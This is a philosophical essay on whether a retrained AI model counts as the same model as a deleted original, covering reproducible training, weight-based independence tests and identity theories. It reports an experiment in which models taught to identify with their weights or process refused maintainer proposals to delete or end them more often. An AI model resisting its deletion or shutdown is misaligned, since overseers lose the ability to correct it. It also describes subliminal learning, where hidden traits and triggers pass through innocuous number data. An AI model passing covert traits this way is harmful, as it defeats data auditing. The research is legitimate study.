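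Restoring a model from a saved file fits this picture well, because it is much like remembering a word and repeating it. A copy with a few damaged digits could still be the same model. Retraining doesn't repeat the original, because the training program never reads the old weights. It is more like coining a new word with the same spelling. So Kaplan's account of words requires the same kind of chain that (IC) requires of physical objects.

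The identity of an expression does not always depend on its causal origin. If two clerks independently write the numeral 7,402,913, which nobody has written before, most people would say they wrote the same numeral. Both clerks followed the rules for writing numbers, and a defender of retraining might compare the recipe to those rules. But the rules matter because they fix what the digits mean, and a model's architecture does that for its weights. The recipe only determines the values of the weights, as a clerk's method of getting a number determines its digits. If one clerk got the number by counting sheep and the other by rolling dice, they would still have written the same numeral.

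Jerrold Levinson's "What a Musical Work Is" (1980) gives origin a larger role in identity. Levinson thought that composers create their works, whereas a bare structure of sounds always existed. He also thought that a work's character depends on who wrote it and when. If Richard Strauss had written the notes of Schoenberg's *Pierrot Lunaire* in 1897, fifteen years before Schoenberg did, the piece would have been even more bizarre and upsetting than Schoenberg's, so it would have been a different work. Levinson concluded that a work is a sound structure as a particular composer indicates it at a particular time.

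How this applies to models depends on what counts as composing. If training the model counts as composing, then each run makes a new work, and the retrained model is related to the original as Strauss's piece would be to Schoenberg's. If writing the recipe counts as composing, then the recipe resembles a score and each run resembles a performance. Two performances of a sonata form a causal fork, since both follow the score and neither copies the other, but they are still performances of one work.

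This is probably the best precedent for a defender of shared origin, because a common source helps make two separately caused things count as the same work. It also gives the recipe a role in identity that the pattern account doesn't. A pianist who happened to improvise the same notes without knowing of the score wouldn't be playing the sonata, and someone who reached 2.625 from 2 and 4 wouldn't have the model that came from 3.

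If a model is like a musical work, it would survive the deletion of its weights as a sonata survives the end of a concert. But retraining would not bring back what was deleted, just as playing the sonata again doesn't bring back last night's performance. The comparison also implies that a model exists before anyone has trained it, since a symphony exists before its first performance. And composers choose their notes, while a developer who writes a recipe has little idea which weights it will produce. The training run is therefore a better candidate for the act of composing, in which case a second run makes a second work.

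Levinson also considered a looser account, on which a work is a sound structure as indicated in a certain musical and historical context. Two composers working independently in exactly the same context could then write the same work. This account resembles the recipe principle, with the recipe as the context, but Levinson preferred to tie each work to its composer and date.

The table shows what these accounts imply about four ways of getting weights after a deletion.

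| What a model is like | Restored from a file | Retrained, same bits | Retrained, slightly different bits | Same bits from other data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pattern | Same | Same | Different | Same |
| One of Kaplan's words | Same | Different | Different | Different |
| One of Levinson's works, composed by the training run | Same | Different | Different | Different |
| One of Levinson's works, with the recipe as its score | Same | Same | Same, like a performance with a wrong note | Different |

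### Doing the same job

A hospital that updates the model inside its X-ray software may well say it still has the same system, because the software does the same job. In *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Andrea Ferrario turns this idea into an exact criterion. Two AI systems are the same system of a given kind if and only if they have the same technical function, such as predicting credit risk, have the same trustworthiness requirements, such as keeping accuracy above 90%, and meet those requirements to the same level. In one simple example, the level is 1 if accuracy is at least 90%, 0.5 if between 70% and 90%, and 0 if lower.

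This criterion does not depend on how the weights were produced. Ferrario describes two parcel-sorting machines that start work in a warehouse on the same day but use different deep-learning models. As long as their levels are equal, they are identical as sorting robots. The warehouse's managers find this hard to accept because the machines differ so much in design and running costs.

The formal criterion compares two systems only if they went into service at the same time, so it doesn't cover a system that a developer builds around the retrained model and launches years later, even if that model works as well as the original. A single system persists if its requirements and levels are the same at the earlier and later times, and Ferrario adds that a continuous path of functioning has to connect the two. He compares a failing system to a watch in pieces and thinks that reassembling the pieces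 produces a different watch, whereas Merricks thought it might be the same one.

If the developer deleted the model and the system stood idle for a year until the retrained model was ready, the result would therefore be a new system. If the developer swapped in the retrained model without interruption, the system would persist, but it would also persist if the replacement came from an unrelated recipe and met the requirements equally well.

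The criterion applies to AI systems, and Ferrario treats a trained model as part of a system, not as a system itself. A system could therefore survive the replacement of its model, as a car can survive a change of engine, without the new model being the same model as the old one.

Applying the same test directly to models would give strange results. With the levels in the simple example, an original with 90.1% accuracy and a retrained version with 89.9% would count as different models even if they agreed on almost every question. Two unrelated models with 91% and 99% would count as the same model if they did the same job under the same requirements. Requiring only nearly equal performance would be worse, because identity has to be transitive and many small differences can add up to a large one. Ferrario requires equal levels partly for that reason.

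A simpler difficulty is that one of the warehouse's two robots can break down while the other keeps working. They are more like two cars of the same make than like a single car.

### Identity as a convention

Glukhov argues that neither behaviour nor weights give a trained model an identity of its own, so people have to adopt a rule of sameness that suits their purpose. Glukhov's argument about behaviour is that tests cover only finitely many inputs, so two models can agree on all of them and still differ elsewhere. Testing can therefore show that two models compute different functions, but not that they compute the same one. For example, *x*² and *x*² + *x*(*x* − 1)(*x* − 2) agree when *x* is 0, 1 or 2, but when *x* is 3 they give 9 and 15.

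Glukhov's conclusion that functional identity is undetermined, not just hard to verify, doesn't follow. The two formulas differ at 3 whether or not anyone tries that input. Similarly, if a language model accepts only inputs up to some maximum length, it has finitely many possible inputs, so two such models either agree on all of them or don't, even though nobody could ever check.

When a retrained model has the same bits as the original, testing is unnecessary, since the same weights, code and arithmetic must give the same outputs. Glukhov's point matters more when a rerun produces slightly different weights, because good test results then don't rule out an input on which the two models give very different answers.

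Many different sets of weights can produce exactly the same outputs. Suppose a network multiplies the result of one internal unit, A, by 2 and the result of another, B, by 5, then adds them. Swapping the units along with their connections changes the order of the stored numbers, but the total is still 2A + 5B. Ten units can be arranged in 3,628,800 different orders. Some architectures also allow continuous changes that leave the outputs unchanged, such as rotating the space in which the network represents words. Anyone who identifies a model with its weights therefore has to say which of these differences make it a different model, perhaps by adopting a standard order for the units.

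This is a good objection to the claim that a model must have one particular string of numbers. It doesn't affect the claim that having the same string is enough to make two models the same, because equal strings stay equal if both are reordered in the same way.

Identifying a model by its training process also requires a convention, because someone has to decide which differences between two runs matter.

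Glukhov mostly addresses a different, practical question. The European Union's AI Act requires information that makes an AI system identifiable and traceable, so regulators need to know whether a retrained model is an update or a new product. People can settle that by agreement, and differently for different purposes, so a customer might treat a retrained model as the same one while an auditor treats it as new. But two people could accept all of these rules and still disagree about whether the model the developer deleted exists again.

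Perhaps they have nothing left to disagree about. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit described a club that stops meeting. Years later, some of its members form a club with the same name and rules. Parfit thought that we could know everything that happened and still be unable to say whether this is the old club or a new one just like it, because there may be no further fact to discover. A retrained model may be a similar case, with the recipe in place of the club's rules. This position is reasonable and addresses the metaphysical question, but Glukhov's points about tests and weights don't establish it.

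Even if identity is partly a matter of convention, the recipe principle can't be a convention about numerical identity. Two models from one recipe can have different weights at the same time, and no agreement can make them one model. The principle does work well as a rule for which models belong to the same edition.

### What a model calls "I"

Hao and Ho tested what happens when training changes what "I" refers to. They taught language models that "I" meant the weights, the running process, the whole family of related models, the model's goal or its stable preferences. They taught each definition through 1,200 short dialogues, which they filtered to remove anything that expressed a wish, an intention or a value. The definitions based on goals and preferences explicitly made origin irrelevant. Under the goal definition, for example, the model was its objective, regardless of how it had acquired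 that objective.

In one test, a maintainer proposed to end one part of the model's deployment, for instance by replacing the weights and deleting every copy. Models that had learned to identify with their weights refused that proposal 45 percentage points more often than the untrained models did. When the proposal was to end the running process, models that had learned to identify with the process refused 52 points more often. The training didn't make the models more protective in general, since refusals fell in 14 of the 20 cases where the proposal threatened something a model had not learned to identify with.

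In the test closest to retraining, the models were told about an identical deployment running elsewhere and asked whether it was them. Models trained on the preference definition said yes in 83% of responses, those trained on the goal definition in 80%, and those trained on the process definition in none. All of these models came from the same five base models and were asked about the same situation.

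If 1,200 dialogues can determine whether the answer is almost always yes or always no, the answer is evidence about the dialogues, not about identity. Hao and Ho write that their findings don't imply that the models have a self beyond the descriptions they produce. The models chose between written options in imaginary situations, and each had only one training run.

Some philosophers think that people's conceptions of themselves help determine what counts as their survival. If that were true of models, what a model meant by "I" would help determine whether it survived, and would not just be evidence of whether it did. A model that identified with its goal would survive any deletion as long as some system pursued that goal. If it identified with its running process instead, it would end whenever the process did. A shared recipe would matter only for a model that had learned to identify with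 its recipe, and a developer could decide whether a model survived retraining by adding some dialogues to its training data.

A retrained model's answers can't show that it is the original. If the recipe trained the original to say that it would survive retraining, the same recipe will train the new model to say that it has survived. The new model's weights and the question it is asked determine how likely it is to claim to be the original, so that likelihood is the same whether the claim is true or false.

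## Retraining that reproduces every bit

On several of these views, it matters whether a rerun reproduces the old weights exactly or only approximately. Most reruns aren't exact, even when the developer has kept the data, code and seed.

### Why the same recipe gives different weights

Computers store numbers in binary with a limited number of digits. The number 0.1 has no exact binary form, just as 1/3 has no exact decimal form, so the computer stores the nearest number it can represent and rounds again after each addition. In the common 64-bit format, 0.1 + 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004, and adding 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001. But 0.2 + 0.3 gives exactly 0.5, and adding 0.1 gives 0.6. The sum of the same three numbers can therefore depend on which two are added first.

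Sometimes the rounding loses the whole answer. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in 32-bit arithmetic. Adding a millionth to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, but subtracting 100 million from itself and then adding the millionth gives a millionth.

Each step of training a large model involves adding long lists of numbers, such as when averaging the slopes over a batch of examples. GPUs, the chips that do this, split each sum among many small processors. In the fastest mode, each processor adds its share to the total as soon as it finishes, so the order of addition depends on tiny delays and can change between two runs on the same chip.

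Using more chips also changes how a sum is divided. In *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) ran a trained language model on one, two, four and eight GPUs without changing its weights. Its accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems varied by more than 4% solely because of the number of GPUs.

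### How small differences grow

In the one-weight run, training shrinks differences, but in networks with many layers it can do the opposite.

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained a 14-layer network to sort small pictures into ten categories, with every source of randomness fixed. They trained it again after changing one starting weight by the smallest amount the number format allows, such as from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. After one pass through the data, the accuracies of the two networks differed by 0.18 percentage points. After three passes, one network was 41.27% accurate and the other 30.85%. By the end of training, they scored 90.0% and 90.12%, but their weights were very different.

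Summers and Dinneen also trained 100 networks for each source of variation. Networks that differed only in their random starting weights disagreed with each other on an average of 10.7% of the test images. Networks that shared all their seeds, and differed only because a low-level software library could vary its order of operations, disagreed on 10.5%.

In that experiment, a rerun with the same seeds differed from the original about as much as a run from new starting weights did. This makes it harder to apply the recipe principle to ordinary reruns.

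A small language model from 2026 behaved in much the same way. *Error Diffusion Replaces Latent Weights* describes twelve continuations of one run from a single checkpoint, with identical weights and random numbers. Rounding alone spread their best losses by 0.016 to 0.018 nats, nearly as much as the 0.02 nats that can separate full reruns. (A gap of 0.02 nats means one model gives the correct next character a probability about 2% higher on average.) Three runs with different seeds, using a model of the same size and a slightly altered training rule, ended 0.017 nats apart.

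The effect of a small difference also depends on when it occurs. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained a network for a while, made two copies, changed one slightly, and finished training both with identical data and no random variation. Early in training, changing a single weight reliably led the copies to different solutions. When the researchers blended the two final sets of weights, the blends performed worse than either network. The same change made later usually had no such effect. Retraining is still vulnerable, because rounding differences can begin at the first step.

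Larger studies mostly vary the seed. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Overall accuracy was similar across seeds, apart from two unstable runs at the largest size. But on two sets of science questions, individual answers from models with different seeds agreed only moderately, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

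In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) found that they could distinguish models trained on exactly the same data by their generated text, even when only the seed differed. This is evidence against James Betker's claim that the dataset is the model, though it may not apply to much larger models trained for longer. The study is not evidence about rerunning the same recipe, because changing the seed changes the recipe.

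### One machine or many

A training run is repeatable if the same machine produces the same bits every time. It is reproducible, in the strict sense that Donaghy and colleagues use, if different kinds of machine produce those bits too.

Training can be made repeatable with a fairly small loss of speed. Most training software has a deterministic mode that computes each sum in a fixed order on a given machine. In 2021, Summers and Dinneen put the slowdown at about 15% for the library they tested. Qiang and colleagues examined a widely used program for attention, the part of a language model that relates each word to the others. Its deterministic mode can reduce the speed of the backward pass, which works out how the weights should change, by as much as 37.9%, because processors have to wait their turn to add. Their method, DASH, reorders the work so that fewer processors sit idle, which makes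 the deterministic version up to 1.28 times faster. The 37.9% and 1.28 figures are for attention's backward pass, not for training as a whole. Qiang and colleagues say that companies increasingly make training repeatable as standard practice because it helps them find out why a run failed.

A developer who wants to retrain a model years later may no longer have the original chips. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) reports that models trained on three types of GPU differed even with the same software, seed and deterministic settings.

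Calculating in 64 bits and rounding to 32 after each stage removed most of the small discrepancies between chips. Occasionally two chips' results still fell on either side of a rounding boundary, so one rounded up and the other down. To prevent this, the first machine logged which way it rounded in close cases, and the second machine rounded the same way. This method produced exactly matching results on all three types of chip.

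*Hawkeye* (2026) instead imitates the original chip. Its software reproduces the matrix multiplications of NVIDIA GPUs bit for bit on an ordinary processor, as long as the user knows which GPU did the original work. It succeeded in every test on large matrices. This might one day make it possible to repeat a training run after its original hardware no longer exists. But if the original run added numbers in whatever order its processors finished, and nobody logged that order, imitating the chip won't recover it.

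### Open-1B

The most thorough attempt so far is Open-1B, a model that Donaghy and colleagues built at the company Gensyn and released in September 2026. Training its 1.61 billion weights took 80,957 steps on 48 GPUs and covered 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The run lasted 29.5 days, including 1.7 days lost to failures and other engineering problems.

Its arithmetic comes from RepOps, a library that *Verde* (2025) described earlier. RepOps does every sum in one fixed order on all hardware, even where a different order would be faster on a particular chip. Chips can also calculate *a* × *b* + *c* with either one rounding or two, and RepOps always uses two. On a machine that keeps two digits, 1.4 × 1.4 + 0.06 comes to 2.0 if the machine rounds only at the end, but to 2.1 if it first rounds 1.96 to 2.0. Because Apple's chips treat extremely small numbers as zero, RepOps makes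 every other chip do the same.

Random numbers are another problem, because the same seed produces different sequences on an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA chip and an Apple chip. In Open-1B, each random number depends only on the seed and the number's position in the sequence, so the hundredth number is the same on any chip, however many chips share the work.

The order of the training text doesn't depend on the size of the cluster either. The seed and the list of data files fix one long sequence of text windows, and the software assigns them to the GPUs in turn. Counting from zero, window 50 goes to GPU 2 in a cluster of 48 GPUs and to GPU 18 in a cluster of 32, but it contains the same text either way.

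At every step, the software also computes a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the data, the weights and the rest of the training state. Anyone who replays a step can check the result against the published hash.

All this makes training take about five times as long. On the same 48 GPUs, ordinary software processed 1,136,000 tokens a second and the reproducible version 217,500. Computing the hashes reduces the speed further, to about 169,400. Because of this slowdown, Donaghy and colleagues trained Open-1B on only a tenth as much text as was used for OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model. Open-1B scored 50.1 on a set of ten standard tests, against 61.5 for OLMo 2 1B.

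Storing a copy of the weights is a more practical way to keep a model recoverable than retraining it exactly. Open-1B's weights take up about 3.2 gigabytes at 16 bits each, which would fit on a cheap memory stick. Reproducibility also adds overhead to the original run, before anyone knows whether the weights will be lost.

### Has anyone done a full rerun?

Someone who audits Open-1B replays a single step, normally starting from a published checkpoint. That isn't retraining, because the checkpoint is a saved state of the original. A full rerun would have to compute the starting weights from the seed and take every step without loading a checkpoint.

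Single-step audits can still establish what a full rerun would produce, even if nobody ever does one. Suppose one auditor confirms that the seed and the first batch lead to the published state after step 1, another confirms that this state leads to the published state after step 2, and so on through all 80,957 steps. A correct rerun from the seed would then have to end with the published weights.

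Donaghy and colleagues don't report a second run from the beginning. The original run stopped several times and resumed from checkpoints, repeating some steps. They compared hashes for those steps, but the repeats started from saved states. A full rerun would be feasible, taking a little under four months at the speed they measured for a single machine with eight GPUs.

Smaller models have come closer. Speck and Shepard's matching runs were strict retraining for only about the first 2% of their length, because the experiment then changed what the runs did.

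Srivastava and colleagues trained an image model with 23 million weights from scratch on different types of GPU and got the same result. (They also fine-tuned a language model with 117 million weights, but fine-tuning starts from existing weights.) The image model is the clearest case of a complete exact rerun, although the second machine copied rounding decisions from the first machine's log, so the second run wasn't entirely independent of the first. Hatta mentions earlier work by Chen and colleagues, who exactly reproduced six open-source models and one commercial model by recording and replaying the sources of variation.

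People have done exact retraining with small models. The published methods should also allow it for a language model the size of Open-1B, but Open-1B's developers haven't reported doing it.

### What the weights can reveal

Suppose a developer has a copy of the original weights on one disk and the result of an exact rerun on another. Could an expert tell which is which?

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) develops tests for the related question of whether two models started from independent random weights. The tests are meant to help companies and auditors find out whether someone has built a model on another company's weights.

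The basic test relies on the fact that random starting weights favour no particular order of a network's internal units. If two models started independently, the seventh unit in one is no more likely to resemble the seventh unit in the other than any other unit. The test shuffles the first model's units, say 99 times, and measures how closely each shuffled version resembles the second model. If the unshuffled version is closer than all 99, either the models are related or they are independent and the result had only a 1% chance of occurring. A faster version pairs the most similar units in the two models and checks whether they are in the same order.

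Zhu and colleagues ran the tests on all 210 pairs from 21 models with the same architecture and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. The tests worked even for a model trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as its ancestor was originally trained on. The researchers also used the tests to confirm that a leaked model from Mistral was derived from Meta's Llama 2.

But the tests check for any shared starting point, so two models that different developers fine-tuned from Llama 2 count as related, although neither came from the other. Two models trained on the same data from different seeds count as independent. A model trained to imitate another model's answers also counts as independent of it.

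Zhu and colleagues don't discuss exact reruns, but their tests would find both the copy and the rerun related to the original, because both go back to the same starting weights. The tests use only the weights, which are identical in the copy and the rerun, so neither these tests nor any future test of the weights could tell the two apart.

The same is true of fingerprints that come from the seed. According to *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026), a language model's random starting weights make it prefer some words to others before any training, and traces of this preference remain detectable throughout training. These traces could help to identify the seed, but the copy and the rerun have the same seed and therefore the same fingerprint.

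The developer could tell which disk holds the rerun only from records outside the weights, such as file dates or server logs.

### When only history differs

When a rerun reproduces every bit, someone who denies that it is the same model can't point to a difference in the result. Only causal history separates the rerun from a restored copy, apart from external facts such as the date and the chips, which don't seem to matter.

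The best argument that the rerun is the original model starts from the fact that it matches the copy bit for bit. If the developer's two disks lost their labels, no test of the weights could show which held the copy and which held the rerun, and no user would be better off with one than the other. If the copy is the original model brought back, it seems arbitrary to deny that the rerun is too, since the only ground for denying it is a fact about the past that has left no trace in either model.

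A variation strengthens the argument. Suppose every copy of Open-1B's final weights is gone, but one checkpoint from step 100 survives. Ana loads the checkpoint and runs the remaining 80,857 steps. Ben starts from the seed, and after 100 steps his machine holds exactly the numbers that Ana loaded. From then on, the two runs match in every bit. Only Ana's model meets Kevin Corcoran's looser causal requirement, because the original's state at step 100 helped to produce it. It seems unlikely that anything important depends on whether that state was loaded from a disk or recomputed.

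One way for defenders of a causal requirement to answer is to adopt Zimmerman's stricter condition, which requires a contribution from the original's last stage. Under that condition, neither Ana nor Ben has the original, which seems sensible because a model at step 100 has barely begun to learn. But the problem returns if the surviving checkpoint comes from the very end. Ana would get the original back by loading that checkpoint, while Ben would have to run all 80,957 steps to reach the same numbers and still wouldn't have the original.

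The other answer is to accept the result. Any view on which history matters implies that two things can be exactly alike and still differ in what they are, because they came about in different ways. People accept this about ordinary objects. Suppose someone drops a coin your grandmother gave you into a box with another coin exactly like it, then shakes the box. One of the coins is still the one she gave you, even though nobody can tell which.

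The standard reply to arguments from exact likeness is that such likeness is only qualitative identity. This seems right as far as it goes, since two bitwise-identical models can run side by side and a developer can change one without changing the other.

The coin case differs from the deleted model's because both coins are in the box, so there are two things and a fact about which is which. After a deletion there is only the rerun, and someone might say that exact likeness is enough to make it the same model when there is no other candidate. The coin case shows that a difference can be real when nobody can detect it, but not that there is such a difference between the rerun and the deleted model. Showing that requires an argument that causal history matters to the persistence of models, such as the argument from the two demons, and the coin case doesn't supply one.

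### What exactness adds to a shared recipe

Even if an exact rerun were the original model, the shared recipe might not be the reason. Suppose a rerun of Open-1B reproduces the old weights exactly, and then a fault flips the last bit of one of the 1.61 billion weights. The recipe hasn't changed, so if the shared recipe made the rerun the original, the flipped bit shouldn't undo that, any more than a scratch turns a table into a different table. If the flipped bit does undo it, then identity depends on the pattern of weights and not on the recipe.

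Training can turn a one-bit difference into very different weights, so two long runs that end with the same bits almost certainly had the same bits all the way through. An exact match is therefore excellent evidence that the second run followed the same recipe, down to the arithmetic. But it gives no reason to believe the recipe principle, which is a claim about what follows from having the same recipe.

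Exactness also affects what people can reasonably mind. Someone who misses a deleted chatbot might be uneasy about a rerun that disagrees with the old model on a tenth of questions. If the rerun matches in every bit, the person can have any conversation that was possible before. A follower of Derek Parfit could say that exact retraining provides everything worth wanting from the model's return, whether or not it is numerically the same model. This may be the most sensible lesson to draw from the unlabelled disks, but it doesn't defend the recipe principle, because it gives up the principle's claim about identity.

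The table shows what the main views imply about a full rerun after every copy of the original's weights has gone.

| View | Rerun with identical bits | Rerun with slightly different weights |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier stages must help to cause later ones, even across a gap | New model | New model |
| Order of making is essential, as Forbes held | New model | New model |
| Chrysippus's view, if the weights are the model's peculiar quality | Original | New model |
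| The Stoic freckles view | Original | Original |
| Recipe principle, with exact arithmetic in the recipe | Original | Principle doesn't apply |
| Recipe principle, with the recipe as developers usually record it | Original | Original |
| A model is a pattern of weights | Same model | Different model |
| Models are the same if they do the same job equally well | Same model | Depends on how well it does the job |

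John Hick would probably have agreed with Chrysippus about a single rerun that produces identical bits. On Glukhov's view, people can choose whether to call the result the same model. Followers of Zimmerman have no reason to treat an exact match as evidence that it is the same model, because the man whom the second demon created was also an exact match.

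## When the recorded recipe carries traces of the original model

The case against calling the retrained model the original rests on the claim that no state of the original helped produce the retrained one. This is clearly true in the one-weight run, because someone could have written down the whole recipe before the run began. Recipes for large models are rarely complete that early, because developers add to them during and after training, and what they add can depend on what the model is doing.

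The original run used all its ingredients before it ended, so any traces of the model in them can come only from unfinished checkpoints. The finished weights can affect only what a developer does with the recipe afterwards, such as deciding which seed to keep.

### Text that the original wrote

In reinforcement learning, a grader scores each of the model's attempts at a task, and the program makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a simple update rule, which for a single attempt is:

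θ ← θ + μ · *R*(*a*) · ∇ log π(*a*, θ)

Here θ stands for the weights, *a* for the text the model has just written, *R*(*a*) for its score and μ for the learning rate. The last term is the direction to move the weights to make that text more probable. So the model is trained partly on its own writing.

A developer who reruns the recipe can either save the text the original model wrote and feed it to the new run, or let the new model write its own. Suppose the target in the third step of the one-weight run is a number the model writes instead of 3, and the model always writes its own weight plus 1. After two steps the weight is 2.25, so the model writes 3.25. The slope is −2, and the run ends with the weight at 2.75.

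Suppose someone had nudged the original from 2.25 to 2.45 just before it wrote. It would have written 3.45 and ended at 2.95. A rerun that reads the saved 3.45 ends at 2.85, so it reproduces half of the nudge's effect. A rerun that writes its own number ends at 2.75 and reproduces none of it. Without a nudge, both reruns end at 2.75, and nobody can tell from the weights which method the developer used.

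For a real model, the two methods agree only if the new model writes exactly the same words. This is difficult because rounding can vary even with the number of requests the software handles at once. Zhang and colleagues fix the order of addition so that neither the number of requests nor the number of chips affects the result, and the program that writes the text calculates the same probabilities as the program that updates the weights. Without such precautions, a single different word can make the runs diverge. A developer who wants an exact rerun therefore has a practical reason to replay the saved text, even though this method lets the original model influence the new one.

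Developers also train models on synthetic data, which is text written by a model for training. If a different, earlier model wrote it, that model is a common cause of the original and the rerun, so the causal structure is still a fork. If an unfinished checkpoint of the original wrote it, the case is like reinforcement learning. The finished original can't have written data for its own training. A developer could add the original's later conversations to the data for the next run, but that would be a new recipe.

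### Subliminal learning

One might expect a new model trained on the original's saved text to learn only its content. It would learn some arithmetic from a page of arithmetic, but nothing peculiar to the original model.

Experiments that Alex Cloud and colleagues first reported in 2025 show otherwise. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure, which starts with two copies of one language model:

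1. The researchers tell one copy, the teacher, that it loves cats, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They discard every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They train the other copy, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining replies, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student questions such as what its favourite animal is.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports a version of this experiment on a model with seven billion weights. The untrained model chose cats in 3.1% of its answers. The figure was 2.9% for a student trained on numbers from an ordinary teacher and 91.1% for a student trained on numbers from the teacher that favored cats.

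Skills can pass from teacher to student this way too. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters in lists of words, then trained a student on the teacher's answers to 11,000 unrelated instructions, after removing any that mentioned spelling or counting letters. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8%, compared with 95.2% for the teacher. In another experiment, a teacher learned to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained only on the teacher's number lists answered in French on 23.5% of such prompts and on none with a man's name.

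Dubiński and colleagues note that Cloud's team found a preference for owls passed between models built on the same base model but not, for example, from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Li and colleagues tested the role of the starting weights with small networks that read handwritten digits. Each network had extra outputs that weren't used for reading digits. One network, the teacher, learned to read digits. Another, the student, then learned only to match the teacher's extra outputs on random noise. A student with the teacher's starting weights read 75.16% of digits correctly, while one with different starting weights read 9.52%, about what guessing would give.

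A model with two weights, *a* and *b*, shows how this can happen. Its answer to some task is *a*, and it has one extra output, *a* + *b*. Both teacher and student start with *a* and *b* at 0. Training on the task moves the teacher's *a* to 1, so its extra output becomes 1. Training the student to match that output raises both of its weights equally, to 0.5 each. The student's answer to the task has moved halfway to the teacher's, although it was never trained on the task. But if the student had started with *a* at 0 and *b* at 3, its extra output would have been 3, and training it to match the teacher's would have lowered both weights by 1. That would have left *a* at −1, further from the teacher's value than before.

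More generally, suppose that the teacher has moved by a small displacement Δ from the shared starting weights, and that *J* is the direction in which the extra output rises fastest. The student's first step is then proportional to *J*(*J* · Δ). Its component towards the teacher is proportional to (*J* · Δ)², which can't be negative, so the step either moves the student towards the teacher or leaves it where it is.

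Later work has weakened the claim that a shared start is necessary for transfer. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found some transfer between models with different starting weights, data and even architectures, but usually much less than between models with a shared start. In their number-list experiments with models of 160 million weights, they counted a run as successful if its student had a stronger preference for the chosen animal than every comparison student.

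| What teacher and student shared | Successful runs | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| The same trained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Neither starting weights nor data order | 19% | 0.8 points |

Tang and colleagues found no consistent benefit from a shared model when students learned from the teacher's full list of next-word probabilities instead of from the numbers it wrote.

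In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) changed models' favourite animal without using a teacher model, by training them on random numbers and leaving out selected ones. The most effective numbers to leave out differed even between models whose recipes were identical except for the seed or the data order. The effect of training on a given text thus depends heavily on the model being trained.

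The effect can also be fragile. Nief and colleagues mostly used LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on and leaves the model's own weights unchanged. A student model whose teacher favored wolves chose wolves in 50.4% of answers when the researchers opened the conversation with the same standard instruction as in training, but in only 12.9% when they left it out. Before training, the figure was 8.9%. The effect vanished in their tests when they trained all the weights, though Tang and colleagues produced it that way with a smaller model.

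None of these experiments replayed the log of a training run, so applying their results to retraining is an inference. But if a rerun matches the original up to the point where the original began generating text, it then trains on text from a model with exactly its own weights, the condition in which the number-list experiments found the strongest transfer. If someone had secretly given the original a preference for owls halfway through training, a rerun trained on its saved text might well acquire that preference too, even if the text never mentioned owls. Unlike a recipe fixed in advance, replayed text can therefore transmit a mark by Salmon's practical test.

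### Changes that engineers made along the way

A large training run can take weeks, and the people in charge monitor it. Suppose that at step 40,000 they see the loss jumping about and lower the learning rate. The recipe now includes the instruction "lower the rate at step 40,000" because of how an unfinished checkpoint behaved. If the checkpoint had behaved differently, the recipe might not include that instruction, and a rerun without it would end with different weights.

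Open-1B's recipe seems at first to carry traces of the original model, because Donaghy and colleagues describe two repairs they made after watching training go wrong. In one case, the gradient (the many-weight version of the slope) began growing slowly after about 116 billion tokens. They traced this to a fault that set part of the attention calculation's gradient to zero, which caused another component to grow to compensate. They corrected the calculation and removed the component. In the other case, training became unstable after about 2,000 steps because of how the program rounded weights to 8 bits. They replaced suspected parts of the setup one at a time until they found the cause, then changed the rounding method.

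But the states that shaped the recipe belonged to an earlier run that they abandoned, not to the one they released. Their charts compare an "original run" with runs that include the repairs, and the published recipe for Open-1B already includes both repairs. If the earlier run had trained smoothly, Open-1B would have had a different recipe, and so would any rerun of it. The earlier run is therefore a common cause of Open-1B and its reruns, and the repairs don't create a causal link from Open-1B to its reruns.

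Open-1B also shows how a recipe can respond to a model's state without containing a trace of it. Its training program skips five steps whenever the gradient's size exceeds 5, which happened twice, at steps 1,782 and 43,737. If the recipe contains this rule, a rerun applies it to its own gradients. A recipe that instead listed the ten skipped steps would carry information from the original. An exact rerun would skip the same ten steps either way.

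The log of rounding decisions that Srivastava and colleagues passed from one machine to another carries traces of the original model, since each entry records a number that the first run was computing at the time. Such traces carry much less information than saved text. An engineer who picks one of four learning rates adds two bits to the recipe, which is too little to convey a trait such as a love of owls.

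### A seed kept for its results

Developers sometimes train with several seeds and keep the one that produced the best model. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) did this openly in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, a study of how traits pass down a line of models. They needed teachers that would answer only with lists of numbers, so they made eight using different seeds. A filter for words removed between 3.5% and 39% of the answers from six of the teachers, and about 98% from the other two. For the main experiment they used seed 0, which they had chosen beforehand, and seeds 2 and 7, which they chose because most of those teachers' answers passed the filter.

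If seed 7's teacher had answered mostly in words, Vo and colleagues would presumably have picked a different seed, and anyone who reran their recipe would get a different model. Here a finished model influenced the choice of seed. That isn't true of seed 0, because its inclusion in the study didn't depend on how its teacher behaved.

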